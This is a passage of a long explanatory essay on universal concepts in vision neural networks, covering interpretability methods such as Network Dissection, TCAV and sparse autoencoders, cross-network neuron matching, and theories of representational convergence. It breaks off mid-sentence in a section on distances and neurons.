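# Universal concepts in vision models and what they explain

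## Concepts inside vision networks and what makes one universal

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image and produces a useful output, such as the name of the object in the picture. It learns to do this through training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the network's inner workings by hand, researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the trained network computes. They keep finding that parts of these networks respond to things people recognise, such as edges, curves, fur, wheels and faces. A universal concept is a pattern of response like these that recurs in separately trained networks, often with different designs, data or tasks. The number of universal concepts depends a good deal on where in a network researchers look and how similar two findings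 must be to count as the same concept.

### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the layer below and sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU. The same weights apply at every position, so each set of weights produces a map of how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image, and a layer with 256 sets produces 256 maps. Each set is called a neuron (many papers say "unit" or "channel"), and the number it outputs for a given image or patch is its activation. Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into patches and carry a list of numbers for each patch through the layers. The terms "neuron" and "activation"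 apply to both designs.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced this process up to neurons that detect dog heads in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into categories that include about a hundred breeds of dog. Early neurons respond to edges and curves, and later ones to eyes, snouts and fur. Then, over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. The pathways join in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Part of the evidence that these neurons detect dog heads is that images the researchers optimised to excite them look like (impossible) dog heads, and so do the real photographs that excite them most.

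A dog's face is a fairly high-level concept, but *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses the word "concept" for anything that generalises beyond particular instances, from colour and orientation through texture to object parts and whole objects. Deeper layers tend to contain higher-level concepts. *FaCT* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a network's decisions back to concepts, gives "red dots" and "curves" as examples from early layers of a convolutional network, and "baby face" and "shoreline" as examples from late ones. A concept can be any pattern that the activations pick out across many images, even if it has no name.

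### Heatmaps, labelled neurons and concept vectors

A common way to explain a single prediction is a heatmap, which uses no concepts. It colours each pixel by how much a small change to that pixel would change the network's score for its answer. If the heatmap for a photograph labelled "Labrador" highlights the face, the reader knows where the evidence is but cannot tell whether it is the shape of the face, the texture of the fur or the wet nose. Each heatmap also covers only one picture, so somebody has to look through many of them to conclude anything about dogs in general. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) make that complaint in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They also cite a more serious problem found by earlier researchers, that networks with randomised weights give heatmaps similar to those of trained networks.

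The simplest place to look for the concept itself is a single neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this into a measurement. They assembled a collection of images in which people had outlined and labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared the marked regions M with the labelled regions L for each concept, across the whole collection:

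score = total area of (M and L) ÷ total area of (M or L)

A neuron would score well for "dog" if its marked regions fell mostly on dogs. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if its score passed 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that the networks rank in the same order at other thresholds. In the top convolutional layer of one network, human raters agreed with 71% of the method's labels for interpretable neurons. In the lowest layer they agreed with only 37%, because the collection had too few labels for simple colours and textures. The method's main limitation is that it cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled.

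Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. If a layer has d neurons, its activations for one image are d numbers, which define a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. There is no obvious reason why the direction for a dog's face should line up with one of these axes. To find it, an analyst collects some pictures of dog faces (about 30 can be enough) and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the dog faces.

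Their method, TCAV, then asks whether the direction matters to an answer. For an image x with activations f(x), let h be the score that the rest of the network computes from those activations for the class "Labrador". The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

which is the rate at which the Labrador score rises as the activations move a little towards "dog face". The TCAV score is the share of Labrador images for which S is positive. Any pile of images yields some vector, even a random pile, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This is an improvement on a heatmap, since it covers a whole class and tests a named concept. But the analyst still has to name the concept first. Someone who asks about dog faces will learn about dog faces, and will not find out that the network has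 a direction for, say, floppy ears against grass.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Another problem with single neurons is that one neuron can respond to several different concepts. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden property that these share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single coherent concept is called monosemantic. The same network has a neuron in a middle layer that responds fairly cleanly to cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The term now usually means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

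Storing two concepts in one number loses little information if they rarely appear together. Suppose dog faces and cars each appear independently in a share p of images. A number h starts at 0, and a dog face adds 1 to it while a car subtracts 1. A decoder then reads "dog face" from the positive part of h and "car" from the negative part. This gives the right answer unless both appear and cancel, which happens in a share p² of images. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and find that the decoder recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% if each concept appears in 1% of images. A purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are, so a linear probe can do badly on a concept that the network represents.

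So packing is useful when concepts are rare and seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions once the features were sparse enough.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. If two concepts each align with one neuron, rotating both concept directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, so reversing the rotation separates the concepts again. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition based on directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to read each concept's value to a stated accuracy.

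A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing without naming any concept in advance. It is a small second network, trained on the activations x of the first. In the popular TopK version it computes

z = TopK(E(x − b)), then x̂ = Dz + b

where training sets E, D and b. E turns the d activations into a much longer list of m candidate numbers. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. D then rebuilds the activations from the few that remain, and training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. The columns of D are the dictionary, and each column is a direction in activation space that researchers read as a candidate concept. If things go well, one entry of z is large on patches with dog faces and zero nearly everywhere else, another does the same for cars, and the dog-and-car neurons come out as sums of the two.

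*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the method of keeping only the k highest activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this method, called TopK, to replace an older penalty on the total size of the entries, which also shrank every active entry towards zero. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active entries directly. It is still used for vision in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which proposes two extra sparsity constraints that act before the highest activations are selected.

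The dictionary is not a reliable list of what the network contains. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several entries. They also cite a result that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values come close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, which is a reason to doubt the standard scores. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that treating each feature as one direction, as the dictionary does, can give only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network. Even if the autoencoder recovers a direction correctly, the network may not use it for anything.

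### What "the same concept" can mean

From here on, a concept is universal to the extent that it recurs in separately trained networks more often than chance allows. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measure how well each dimension of one network reappears, on average, in all the others they compare. They then correct for the agreement that remains after they shuffle the images, which destroys any real correspondence. Within that set of networks, a score near 0 means chance-level agreement and a score near 1 means that the dimension reappears consistently. The term "universal" has stuck, although it poorly describes a property that comes in degrees and depends on which networks are compared.

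A concept can be shared between networks in stricter or looser senses. Suppose networks A and B both handle dogs well. In the strictest sense, a neuron in A and a neuron in B rise and fall together over the same images, both peaking on dog faces. Rosetta Neurons, pairs that are each other's closest match by correlation, are shared in this sense. A looser sense requires only that a linear map from A's activations to B's carries A's dog-face direction onto a dog-face direction in B, whichever neurons each network spreads it over. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looks for roughly this kind of sharing by giving several networks one common set of dictionary entries. A still looser sense ignores directions and compares similarity structure, such as whether two bulldogs lie close together in both networks and far from a lorry in both. The loosest sense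 concerns only behaviour, and requires that A and B give the same answers.

Evidence that a concept is universal in a looser sense does not show that it is universal in a stricter one. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-neuron layer in a trained network. The rotation preserves all distances between images, and a linear map recovers every original direction. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs are also unchanged. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors among its neurons. Two networks could therefore agree completely in behaviour, similarity structure and directions, and still have few interpretable neurons in common. The drop in detectors also shows that a trained network's neurons are not arbitrary axes, which makes it worth looking for matching neurons across networks.

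Similarity structure can also agree when a direction is missing. Imagine that the dog-face direction accounts for 1% of the variance in A's activations, and that B lacks it but otherwise matches A. Squared distances between images would then differ by about 1% on average, and the two similarity tables would look almost the same. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge the general point: dimensions that vary little across the images contribute little to the similarities. (The grades are not a strict ladder here. If the distances agreed exactly, one network's activations would have to be a rotated copy of the other's, while a linear map that stretches one axis keeps the directions and changes the distances.)

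If network A recognised dogs by the face and network B by the fur, they would give the same answers on ordinary photographs and differ only on unusual images, such as a shaved dog or a fur rug. Mahner and colleagues cite work in which similar behaviour arose from very different representations. Olah and colleagues raise a similar concern about single neurons, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly despite being importantly different features. A high correlation between neurons in two networks is therefore good evidence that they respond to the same images, but weaker evidence that they represent the same concept.

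Comparing neurons can also understate how similar two networks' concepts are, because the networks may store the same concepts but mix them differently across their neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) makes this claim in its title.

### From a question to a hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked early on whether different networks learn the same features. They trained four networks with the same design, similar to AlexNet, on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, scoring between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then correlated the activations of neurons in the same layer of different networks and used the correlations to match neurons in two ways. The first method matched each neuron with the most correlated neuron in the other network,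 even if several neurons shared the same match. The second matched neurons one to one.

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, while for others the best match correlated at only about 0.3. The share of neurons without a reasonable one-to-one match was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in convolutional layers one to five. So the simple detectors near the input mostly recurred as individual neurons, while those in the middle layers mostly did not. The 92% is surprisingly high because the networks differed only in their random start, which is about as favourable a setting for universality as one could design.

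Part of the shortfall came from the strictness of the test. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover human faces where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a match even though both networks cover faces. When they predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, they needed only a few neurons in the first two layers, an average of 4.7 in one layer and 2.5 in the other. They concluded that networks share small subspaces (sets of directions spanned by a few neurons) but span them with different neurons. In other words, networks share directions more than they share individual neurons. The linear prediction worked poorly in the higher layers, where a dog's face would be represented, and they could not say why. Bau and colleagues later found that retraining a network from new random starts gives similar numbers of concept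 detectors. This is consistent with networks sharing concepts, but the detectors could still be for different concepts after each retraining.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative. The first is that features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, such as the one that assembles a dog's head. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". This goes further than anything Li and colleagues tested, because it covers different designs and tasks, as well as the connections between features.

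The evidence was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors of the boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four network architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and had found a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. The dog-head neuron is not among their cross-network examples. They said a proper test would require researchers to characterise several features closely, show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

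Olah and colleagues thought their research programme could continue even if universality turned out to be false, since one can still study the circuits of a single network. But the answer would affect which research is worth doing. If the claim holds in its strongest form, they write, one could imagine a periodic table of visual features, catalogued across networks. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few networks that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

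## How shared concepts change what counts as an explanation

Most research on the inside of vision networks studies how one trained network computes its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each component does, and checking the descriptions. Researchers who look for universal concepts instead want to explain why separately trained networks learn some of the same concepts. A full explanation would cover which concepts recur, what in the data or the task produces them, and how a given network's concepts differ from the shared ones.

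### One photograph, explained both ways

Suppose network A correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog". An analyst who studies only A finds three active concepts in its last layer: dog face, fur and lawn. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the active concepts, so the analyst can see how much each one adds. Dog face adds 4.0 to the "dog" score, fur adds 2.0 and lawn adds 1.8, for a total of 7.8. The runner-up, "wolf", scores 6.5. The analyst then sets the lawn concept to zero. If lawn added nothing to the "wolf" score, the "dog" score drops to 6.0 and the label changes to "wolf", which shows that A's correct label depended partly on the lawn.

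This is a good explanation of what happened in A. But it leaves open whether any network trained on photographs would have a dog-face concept, or whether A has one because of some accident of its training.

On the universal view, the analyst looks for the same three concepts in nine other networks with different designs and training photographs. Suppose dog face and fur appear in all nine, but lawn helps the "dog" score in only one. Dog faces plausibly recur because most photographs of dogs show the face, and because the face separates a dog from a sheep when fur doesn't. Network A's use of lawn is unusual, and the obvious place to look for the cause is its training set, which may show most dogs on grass and most wolves on snow.

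Explaining a recurring concept by the task requires some account of how concepts form. Räz (2023) sketches one in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, a philosopher's review of the tools for finding concepts. A network has limited capacity, so concepts that help with several labels are especially useful to it. Fur, heads and paws help identify both cats and dogs, while horns are positive evidence only for cows. A network that learns to label hangars and airfields can acquire an aeroplane detector even if aeroplanes are not among its labels. If this account is right, changing the labels should change the concepts, which researchers can test by training more networks.

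The two kinds of explanation therefore need different tests. The analyst tests a claim about A by intervening in A, as with the lawn. A claim about universal concepts can be tested by training new networks. The next one to learn from ordinary animal photographs should have a dog-face concept, and a copy of A retrained on dogs photographed indoors should stop counting grass in favour of "dog". Lee (2026) asks in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims, and claims about universal concepts at least have the right form for this.

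Explanations based on shared concepts can't replace the study of single networks, though. The fact that ten networks have a dog-face concept isn't evidence that A used its own on this photograph, and only A's weights can show that the grass was the deciding factor. The universal explanation also depends on which networks are compared. If the other nine had been trained on A's photographs, all ten might have used the grass, and the analyst would have counted it as a shared concept.

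### What a common stock would be good for

The most practical argument for universal concepts is that they make it easier to analyse many networks. Thasarathan and colleagues write that the number of capable networks keeps growing, and that their risks become unmanageable when researchers analyse each network in isolation. They propose looking for a "canonical basis", one set of concepts for describing many networks, and expect it to help with reducing risks, designing models and complying with regulation. An analyst with separate concept dictionaries for three networks has to interpret three lists and then work out which entries correspond. A common dictionary would give the analyst a single list, in which the same entry stands for dog faces in all three networks.

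Researchers would save more work if those interpretations also held for a fourth network, because they could then carry findings over to the next model. This is the most important part of the argument, since the field replaces its models every few months, but it is also the least secure. Thasarathan and colleagues report experiments on three networks. Success on those makes transfer to a fourth more plausible, but somebody still has to check it for each new model.

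In the talk *In Search of Universal Concepts*, Derpanis (2026), one of the same researchers, makes the broader claim that networks organise visual knowledge around reusable concepts, and that finding and aligning these will help people interpret, compare and eventually design vision systems. As part of his case, he reports that a method for discovering concepts in video networks found many of the same mechanisms whether or not the training used human labels, and that the discovered concepts could be used to pick out objects in video without further training for that task. The second result is a different kind of gain, because a concept can help pick out objects even if it explains nothing about a particular decision.

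Recurrence might also help researchers find concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses Rosetta Neurons, which Dravid and other collaborators identified across a range of vision models in 2023. Researchers can find these matched pairs without outlined and labelled objects, example pictures of dog faces or a sparse autoencoder. The matching should favour legible neurons, because a neuron dominated by one concept can have a counterpart in any network that isolates the same concept. A neuron that mixes several concepts is unlikely to have a good match, since another network will probably mix them differently.

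The result is a list of candidates that someone still has to inspect and name. Dravid and colleagues state that the list doesn't cover everything the networks share, since some shared computation may occur in circuits or in directions that no single neuron represents.

Analysts could still use such a list to decide which neurons to inspect first. The larger vision models in that work have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand, and most neurons in large models are hard to interpret. If recurring neurons are interpretable more often than the rest, it makes sense to start with them. The same reasoning applies to language models. Dravid and colleagues recount that Gurnee and colleagues (2024) studied shared neurons in small GPT-2 models with different random seeds. But Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller fraction of the network as models grow, so the list covers less of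 it. A neuron with no counterpart in other models may also matter a great deal to its own network.

### Shared concepts that people cannot understand

The definition of a universal concept doesn't require that people can understand it. Räz points out that some of what a network represents may be inaccessible or incomprehensible to humans. He also notes that adversarial examples, inputs on which an otherwise successful network fails, may contain patterns useful for prediction. If ten networks all relied on such a pattern, it would be as universal as a dog's face, but telling someone that it caused the label "dog" would not help them understand the label.

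There is some reason to take this seriously for newer networks. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as vision networks reach or pass human accuracy, their alignment with primate perception and brain responses has levelled off, and in some cases worsened. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting features from four large general-purpose models than features from an older-style network trained on labelled categories. Neither study examines the concepts that networks share separately from the rest, so the shared ones may still be easier to interpret.

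The best reply is that recurrence is only needed to pick out candidate concepts, and experiments can separately settle whether people understand them. Studying an obscure concept may even be a better use of effort if it is shared, since understanding it once would help with every network that has it. This seems right as a research strategy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know today why the network labeled an image "dog".

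### Shared data and shared mistakes

Networks may also agree because they learned from the same unrepresentative photographs. Suppose the training sets of all ten networks show dogs mainly on grass. A lawn concept would then appear in all ten, and a catalogue of universal concepts would list it as part of how networks recognise dogs. Comparing the networks would hide the mistake, and a reader who takes agreement as a sign of truth would trust the lawn concept more because the networks share it.

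Dravid and colleagues note that earlier work links the recurrence of concepts across models to stable features of the data rather than quirks of any one model. A defender of the universal view can accept this. The explanation was supposed to identify what in the data produces each concept, and the fact that everyone's photographs show dogs on grass is a good answer. The explanation is misleading only if the analyst skips that step and treats the recurrence itself as the explanation.

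Still, the reply requires networks whose data differ in the relevant way. Räz discusses a related requirement for methods, which he calls robustness analysis. If several imperfect methods detect the same concept, that should raise confidence in it, provided the methods don't all depend on the same assumption. The same condition applies to networks. Ten networks trained on the same photographs are closer to one observation than to ten, at least on whether grass has anything to do with dogs. Changing the architecture or the random seed doesn't fix this. Training on dogs photographed in kitchens might, but a bias found in nearly all available photographs would remain after most changes of dataset.

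### What the images leave open

A deeper difficulty is that a set of images does not settle what a concept means. Räz relies on an old distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. He thinks a network has a concept's meaning only if it represents some of the relations between concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Every method he reviews examines a concept through a limited set of instances, which is only part of its extension and is compatible with many different meanings.

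Räz gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to the region of an image where people see an aeroplane. People call it a plane detector, but it might be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions pick out the same pixels in ordinary photographs of airfields, so looking at more such photographs won't show which is right. Räz treats this as a version of the indeterminacy of reference, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised about words.

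Räz finds a second problem in Network Dissection's fixed list of labels, which is that the best-fitting label may only be the best of a bad lot. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen originally made this argument against scientists who infer that their best available hypothesis is true. Letting people inspect the images removes the limit on labels but reintroduces the problem of the shiny tube. Synthesising an image that excites the neuron doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to interpret the image, which depends partly on the settings used to make it look natural. TCAV gives the analyst more control, since the example pictures can in principle be unlimited in number and variety, but a finite set of dog-face pictures is still only part of the concept's extension.

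Finding the same concept in more networks doesn't obviously help identify what the concept is. If "dog face" and "two dark spots above a third" fit every image in the test set equally well, adding a hundred networks doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It could even hide a difference between the networks, if half of them detect faces and the other half detect spots.

The analyst needs different images to separate the two descriptions, such as a dog with its eyes closed or three buttons on a coat. Comparing networks can help to find them. Thasarathan and colleagues take one entry of their common dictionary and optimise an image to excite it in each network separately. In photographs, the regions where one entry responds look like brown grass, but the optimised images for some of the networks include birds. A researcher who looked only at the photographs could have missed the birds. Even their "dog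 face" entry leaves out the eye regions, so the name describes the pattern only loosely.

Räz thinks researchers can partly overcome the problem. He suggests combining methods and building synthetic datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the animals. Researchers would then know which concepts were available to the network and could test whether TCAV or feature visualisation recovers them. He says the hard part is finding a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts.

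Räz's paper raises another complication that bears on universality, although he doesn't apply it there. He describes research on colour words, in which languages with more colour terms divide the same palette more finely. The whole division changes with the number of terms, so what one word covers depends on which other words the language has. Räz suggests that concepts in a network may behave similarly. If so, "dog face" might cover something different in a network that distinguishes a hundred breeds than in one that only separates dogs from lorries, and matching concepts one at a time could miss this.

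### What an auditor needs

Someone who checks a network before a hospital or police force uses it wants to know what is wrong with that network and has little interest in what it shares with others. Lee argues that interpretability should serve as evaluation, which includes finding subtly faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs and using an understanding of its weaknesses to predict problems. In the dog example, a catalogue of universal concepts would list the face and the fur, which work well, but omit the lawn, the one concept that will cause trouble when a dog appears on snow.

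An analyst can't tell what is unusual about a network without knowing what it shares with others. Thasarathan and colleagues used their common dictionary for three networks to look for entries that respond in only one. For DINOv2, a network trained without human labels, they found entries for lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the corners of box-like objects. An analyst with only DINOv2's dictionary might have found the same entries, but would not have known that the other two networks showed no matching response.

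This is only a partial answer. The DINOv2 entries look like abilities, and it's unclear whether the same search would find faults. Thasarathan and colleagues also observe that training a dictionary on several networks at once favours concepts that all of them represent well, because those reduce the total error most. Such a dictionary is therefore very unlikely to include a rare quirk of one network. A fault that every network has, like the lawn in the shared photographs, will not appear among the departures from the shared concepts. An auditor would do well to start with the shared concepts and then study the network directly.

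### Comparing models instead of methods

*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a position paper for a computer vision workshop, argues that researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing methods such as heatmaps, feature visualisation, concepts and circuits. It argues that they have spent little effort on the question the methods were meant to answer, which is how interpretable the models are and whether they are becoming more so.

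They ask for two kinds of work. One is to characterise and compare what different models represent and compute, which they think existing tools can already do. The search for universal concepts fits here, although finding differences can be just as informative. The other is to find out whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. By these people they mean independent evaluators, on whom trust and certification depend, not experts confirming what they already expect. They insist that researchers have to measure this understanding and can't infer it.

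The second request seems hard to dispute, and it sets a higher standard than a researcher's judgement that a cluster of images looks like dog faces. The first depends on whether the tools are as mature as Colin, Oliver and Serre say. In 2023, Räz called the available methods for detecting concepts unreliable, for reasons that better engineering alone wouldn't remove. Comparing models also makes flaws in a method more serious, since a flaw that affects models unequally can change their ranking. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which the three wrote with other researchers, describes such a case: in an older test, people could beat chance by elimination, by different margins for different networks, and correcting for this reversed the ranking of two of them. So even if researchers shifted their attention to models, the methods would still need a good deal of work.

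### Four questions for the evidence

The objections suggest what to ask of any claim that a concept is universal.

1. Does the concept recur beyond a null baseline? Some apparent sharing is guaranteed. If a researcher correlates every neuron in one network with every neuron in another, the pair with the highest correlation overall must be mutual best matches, even if neither network has had any training. A count of matches therefore needs a comparison with untrained networks or with data whose correspondence the researcher has destroyed.

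2. Does it mean the same in each network? Agreement on ordinary photographs leaves the shiny tube and the plane tied. Better evidence would come from images chosen to separate the candidate meanings, or from images optimised for each network in turn.

3. Can people understand it? The test is whether people who had no part in the research can predict where the concept will respond in a new image, or describe it accurately.

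4. Does the network use it? A concept can recur, and even account for much of a network's activations, without affecting the answer. The direct test is to remove or change the concept and see whether the output changes, as the analyst did with the lawn.

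## Theoretical reasons to expect shared concepts, and their limits

A good theory of shared concepts would predict which networks agree, and about what, before anyone compared them. The best-known theories make such predictions, but about whole representations, meaning all the activations a layer produces. Two networks can agree on how similar any two images are without having matching neurons, so a theory can be right about representations without predicting whether both networks have a neuron for dog faces.

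### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure of the world behind them. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence.

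One reason to expect shared concepts is that few representations are good enough for many tasks. A network that only has to separate dogs from lorries can use fur, legs or the absence of wheels. If it also has to distinguish a hundred breeds and detect which way each dog is facing, most of those shortcuts fail. Another reason is capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may both be unable to compute it and learn different approximations, while two large ones are more likely to reach it, even if their designs differ. But a large network can also compute many needlessly complicated solutions, which makes agreement less likely. Huh and colleagues therefore also need their third argument, that training favours simple solutions and does so more strongly in larger networks.

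These arguments make convergence plausible but don't prove it. The argument from tasks can show at most that representations agree up to a rotation, or up to some other change that later layers can reverse. Adding tasks never rules out rotated versions of a representation, because the next layer can undo a rotation of the activation space.

Huh and colleagues do prove something for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn by contrast, which means learning to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such network represents observations a and b by vectors f(a) and f(b) with

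f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If a dog and a lawn appear together three times as often as they would by chance, the right-hand side is log 3 (about 1.1) plus the constant. These frequencies are facts about the world, so a network trained on captions would arrive at the same inner products as one trained on photographs. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. A layout computed from which colours occur near each other in photographs resembles one from language models, and both resemble the layout of human colour perception.

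The proof strictly holds only if every observation completely determines the state of the world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Photographs don't meet this condition, since a photo of a dog from behind doesn't show its face. Huh and colleagues also expect no convergence between systems built for narrow purposes, and note that researchers may be producing similar networks because they share habits and hardware. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

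### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues needed a way to compare two layers whose neurons don't correspond. They used mutual nearest neighbours. For each image i, one finds the k images closest to it in network A and the k closest in network B, and computes

score(i) = number of images on both lists ÷ k

then averages over all the images. If k is 10 and the two networks agree on four of a bulldog's ten nearest neighbours, the bulldog scores 0.4. The measure ignores how close the neighbours are and in what order they come.

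Huh and colleagues applied it with k = 10 to 78 vision networks and 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 classification tasks each solved, counting a task as solved if a network reached 80% of the best performance among the 78. Networks that solved more tasks were more alike. This fits the hypothesis, but 60 of the 78 were residual networks (a kind of convolutional network) trained by contrastive learning. Most of those 60 were trained on different image collections, many of them synthetic, so some of the variety among weak networks may come from their training images.

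Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a large difference still to be explained.

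A stricter alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of images in each network, centres both tables, and measures how well they match:

CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) ÷ √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

where K and L are the two centred tables. CKA uses the similarity between a bulldog and a lorry as well as that between two bulldogs. Huh and colleagues tried it first and found only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They defend their switch to neighbours on the grounds that the precise similarity of unrelated things may not matter. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of convergence weaker than the word "reality" suggests.

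### When equal outputs force equal representations

A different line of theory asks what follows if two networks give the same answers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that end as most classifiers do. The last layer represents image x by M numbers, f(x). Each label y has its own vector of weights g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). For the labels "dog" and "wolf", this gives

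log [P(dog) ÷ P(wolf)] = (g(dog) − g(wolf)) · f(x)

Suppose networks A and B assign the same probabilities to every image. The left-hand side is then the same for both, so each pair of labels gives a linear equation between A's representation and B's. With M independent equations one can solve for one representation in terms of the other:

f_A(x) = T f_B(x)

where T is an invertible matrix that is the same for all images. So if an analyst can read "dog face" from A's last layer as a weighted sum of neurons, some other weighted sum gives exactly the same readings in B. The networks would then share directions, though not necessarily neurons.

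Real vision networks fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways. The theorem requires two networks to assign exactly the same probability to every label, not just to agree on the winning label. It also requires at least one more label than the layer just before the output has dimensions. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that layer has 2,048 dimensions, but the usual ImageNet task has only 1,000 labels. Those labels give at most 999 independent equations, so more than half of the dimensions can differ freely between two networks that agree on every output. The theorem doesn't cover networks with different label sets. It also applies only to the layer just before the output, while many of the concepts that interest researchers, such as curves, fur and snouts, form earlier.

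Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained networks approach the ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate most strongly. In a simulation with 18 labels and a two-dimensional last layer, the correlation rose to its maximum during training. For networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, it rose with more data and with more hidden neurons. Four sizes of the language model GPT-2 were more linearly related in the last layer than in the three earlier layers tested, as expected from the theory. But the researchers didn't test ordinary classifiers on real photographs.

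Two networks can agree and both be wrong about the world. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing that a network represents the world correctly, by adding assumptions about where images come from. In their model, a few hidden variables, such as colour and position, determine each image. Each class has a centre in the space of these variables, and its members scatter evenly around it. There must be enough classes, sufficiently spread out, and no two settings of the variables may produce the same image. They prove that, under these assumptions, a network trained with a separate label for every image recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map if it perfectly minimises its training error. They extend the guarantee to ordinary classification and report that stand-ins for such variables can be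 read out linearly from networks trained on ImageNet.

If those assumptions held, they would explain why a dog-face direction recurs across networks. The variable would be part of how the images arise, and any network that trained well enough would find it. But the assumptions are strong. Photographs of dogs don't scatter evenly around a typical dog, since dogs vary far more in breed and pose than in number of ears. When an object is hidden, different settings of the variables can produce the same image, contrary to the theorem's assumption. No large network reaches the perfect minimum that the theorem requires, either. The theorem is best read as showing that classification alone can force networks to share directions, but not that it does so in practice.

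### The same distances with different neurons

Suppose network A has two neurons, x for dog faces and y for lawns, which are independent and have equal variance. Network B has two neurons as well:

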